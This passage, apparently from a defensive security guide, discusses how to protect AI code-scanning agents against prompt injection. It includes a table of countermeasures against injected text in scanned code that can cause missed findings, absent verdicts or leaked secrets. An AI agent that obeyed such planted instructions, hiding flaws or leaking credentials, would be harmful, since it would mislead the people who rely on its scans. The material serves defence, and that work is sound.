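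In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues consider a coding agent that uses third-party libraries. In their most cautious design, a separate model converts each library into a strict list of its functions, with a limit on the length of names, and the coding agent reads only that list. This suits an agent that needs to call a library, but not a scanner, which has to find vulnerabilities in the code that the list leaves out.

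### Which measure addresses which harm

| Measure | Missed finding | No verdict | Leaked secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injected instructions | Helps against orders, little against false claims | Little effect | Makes a leak less likely |
| Separate static analysis | Catches flaws that its rules cover | Still gives a result | No effect |
| Passes with and without comments | Helps when the text is in a comment | Helps when the text is in a comment | No effect |
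| Alerts about injection attempts | Help with crude orders | Help if a person investigates | Help if the software stops the scan |
| Scanning without credentials | No effect | No effect | Protects every credential left out |
| Read-only, limited token | No effect | No effect | Limits what the agent can read and change |
| No outbound network | No effect | No effect | Closes direct routes, but not the report |
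| No commands on strangers' changes | May reduce detection | No effect | Prevents theft by a program the agent runs |
| Approval before publication | Rarely helps | Makes the gap visible | Helps if the secret is recognisable |
| CaMeL or Fides | Little effect | Little effect | Blocks the flows that the rules forbid |

A classifier with no tools gains little from the protections in the lower half of the table unless the code contains secrets. Its operator should focus on static analysis and on handling missing verdicts. An agent that scans dependencies every night needs protection in all three columns. Removing its credentials usually takes less work than adopting CaMeL or Fides, which are better reserved for scans that must combine private data with strangers' code.
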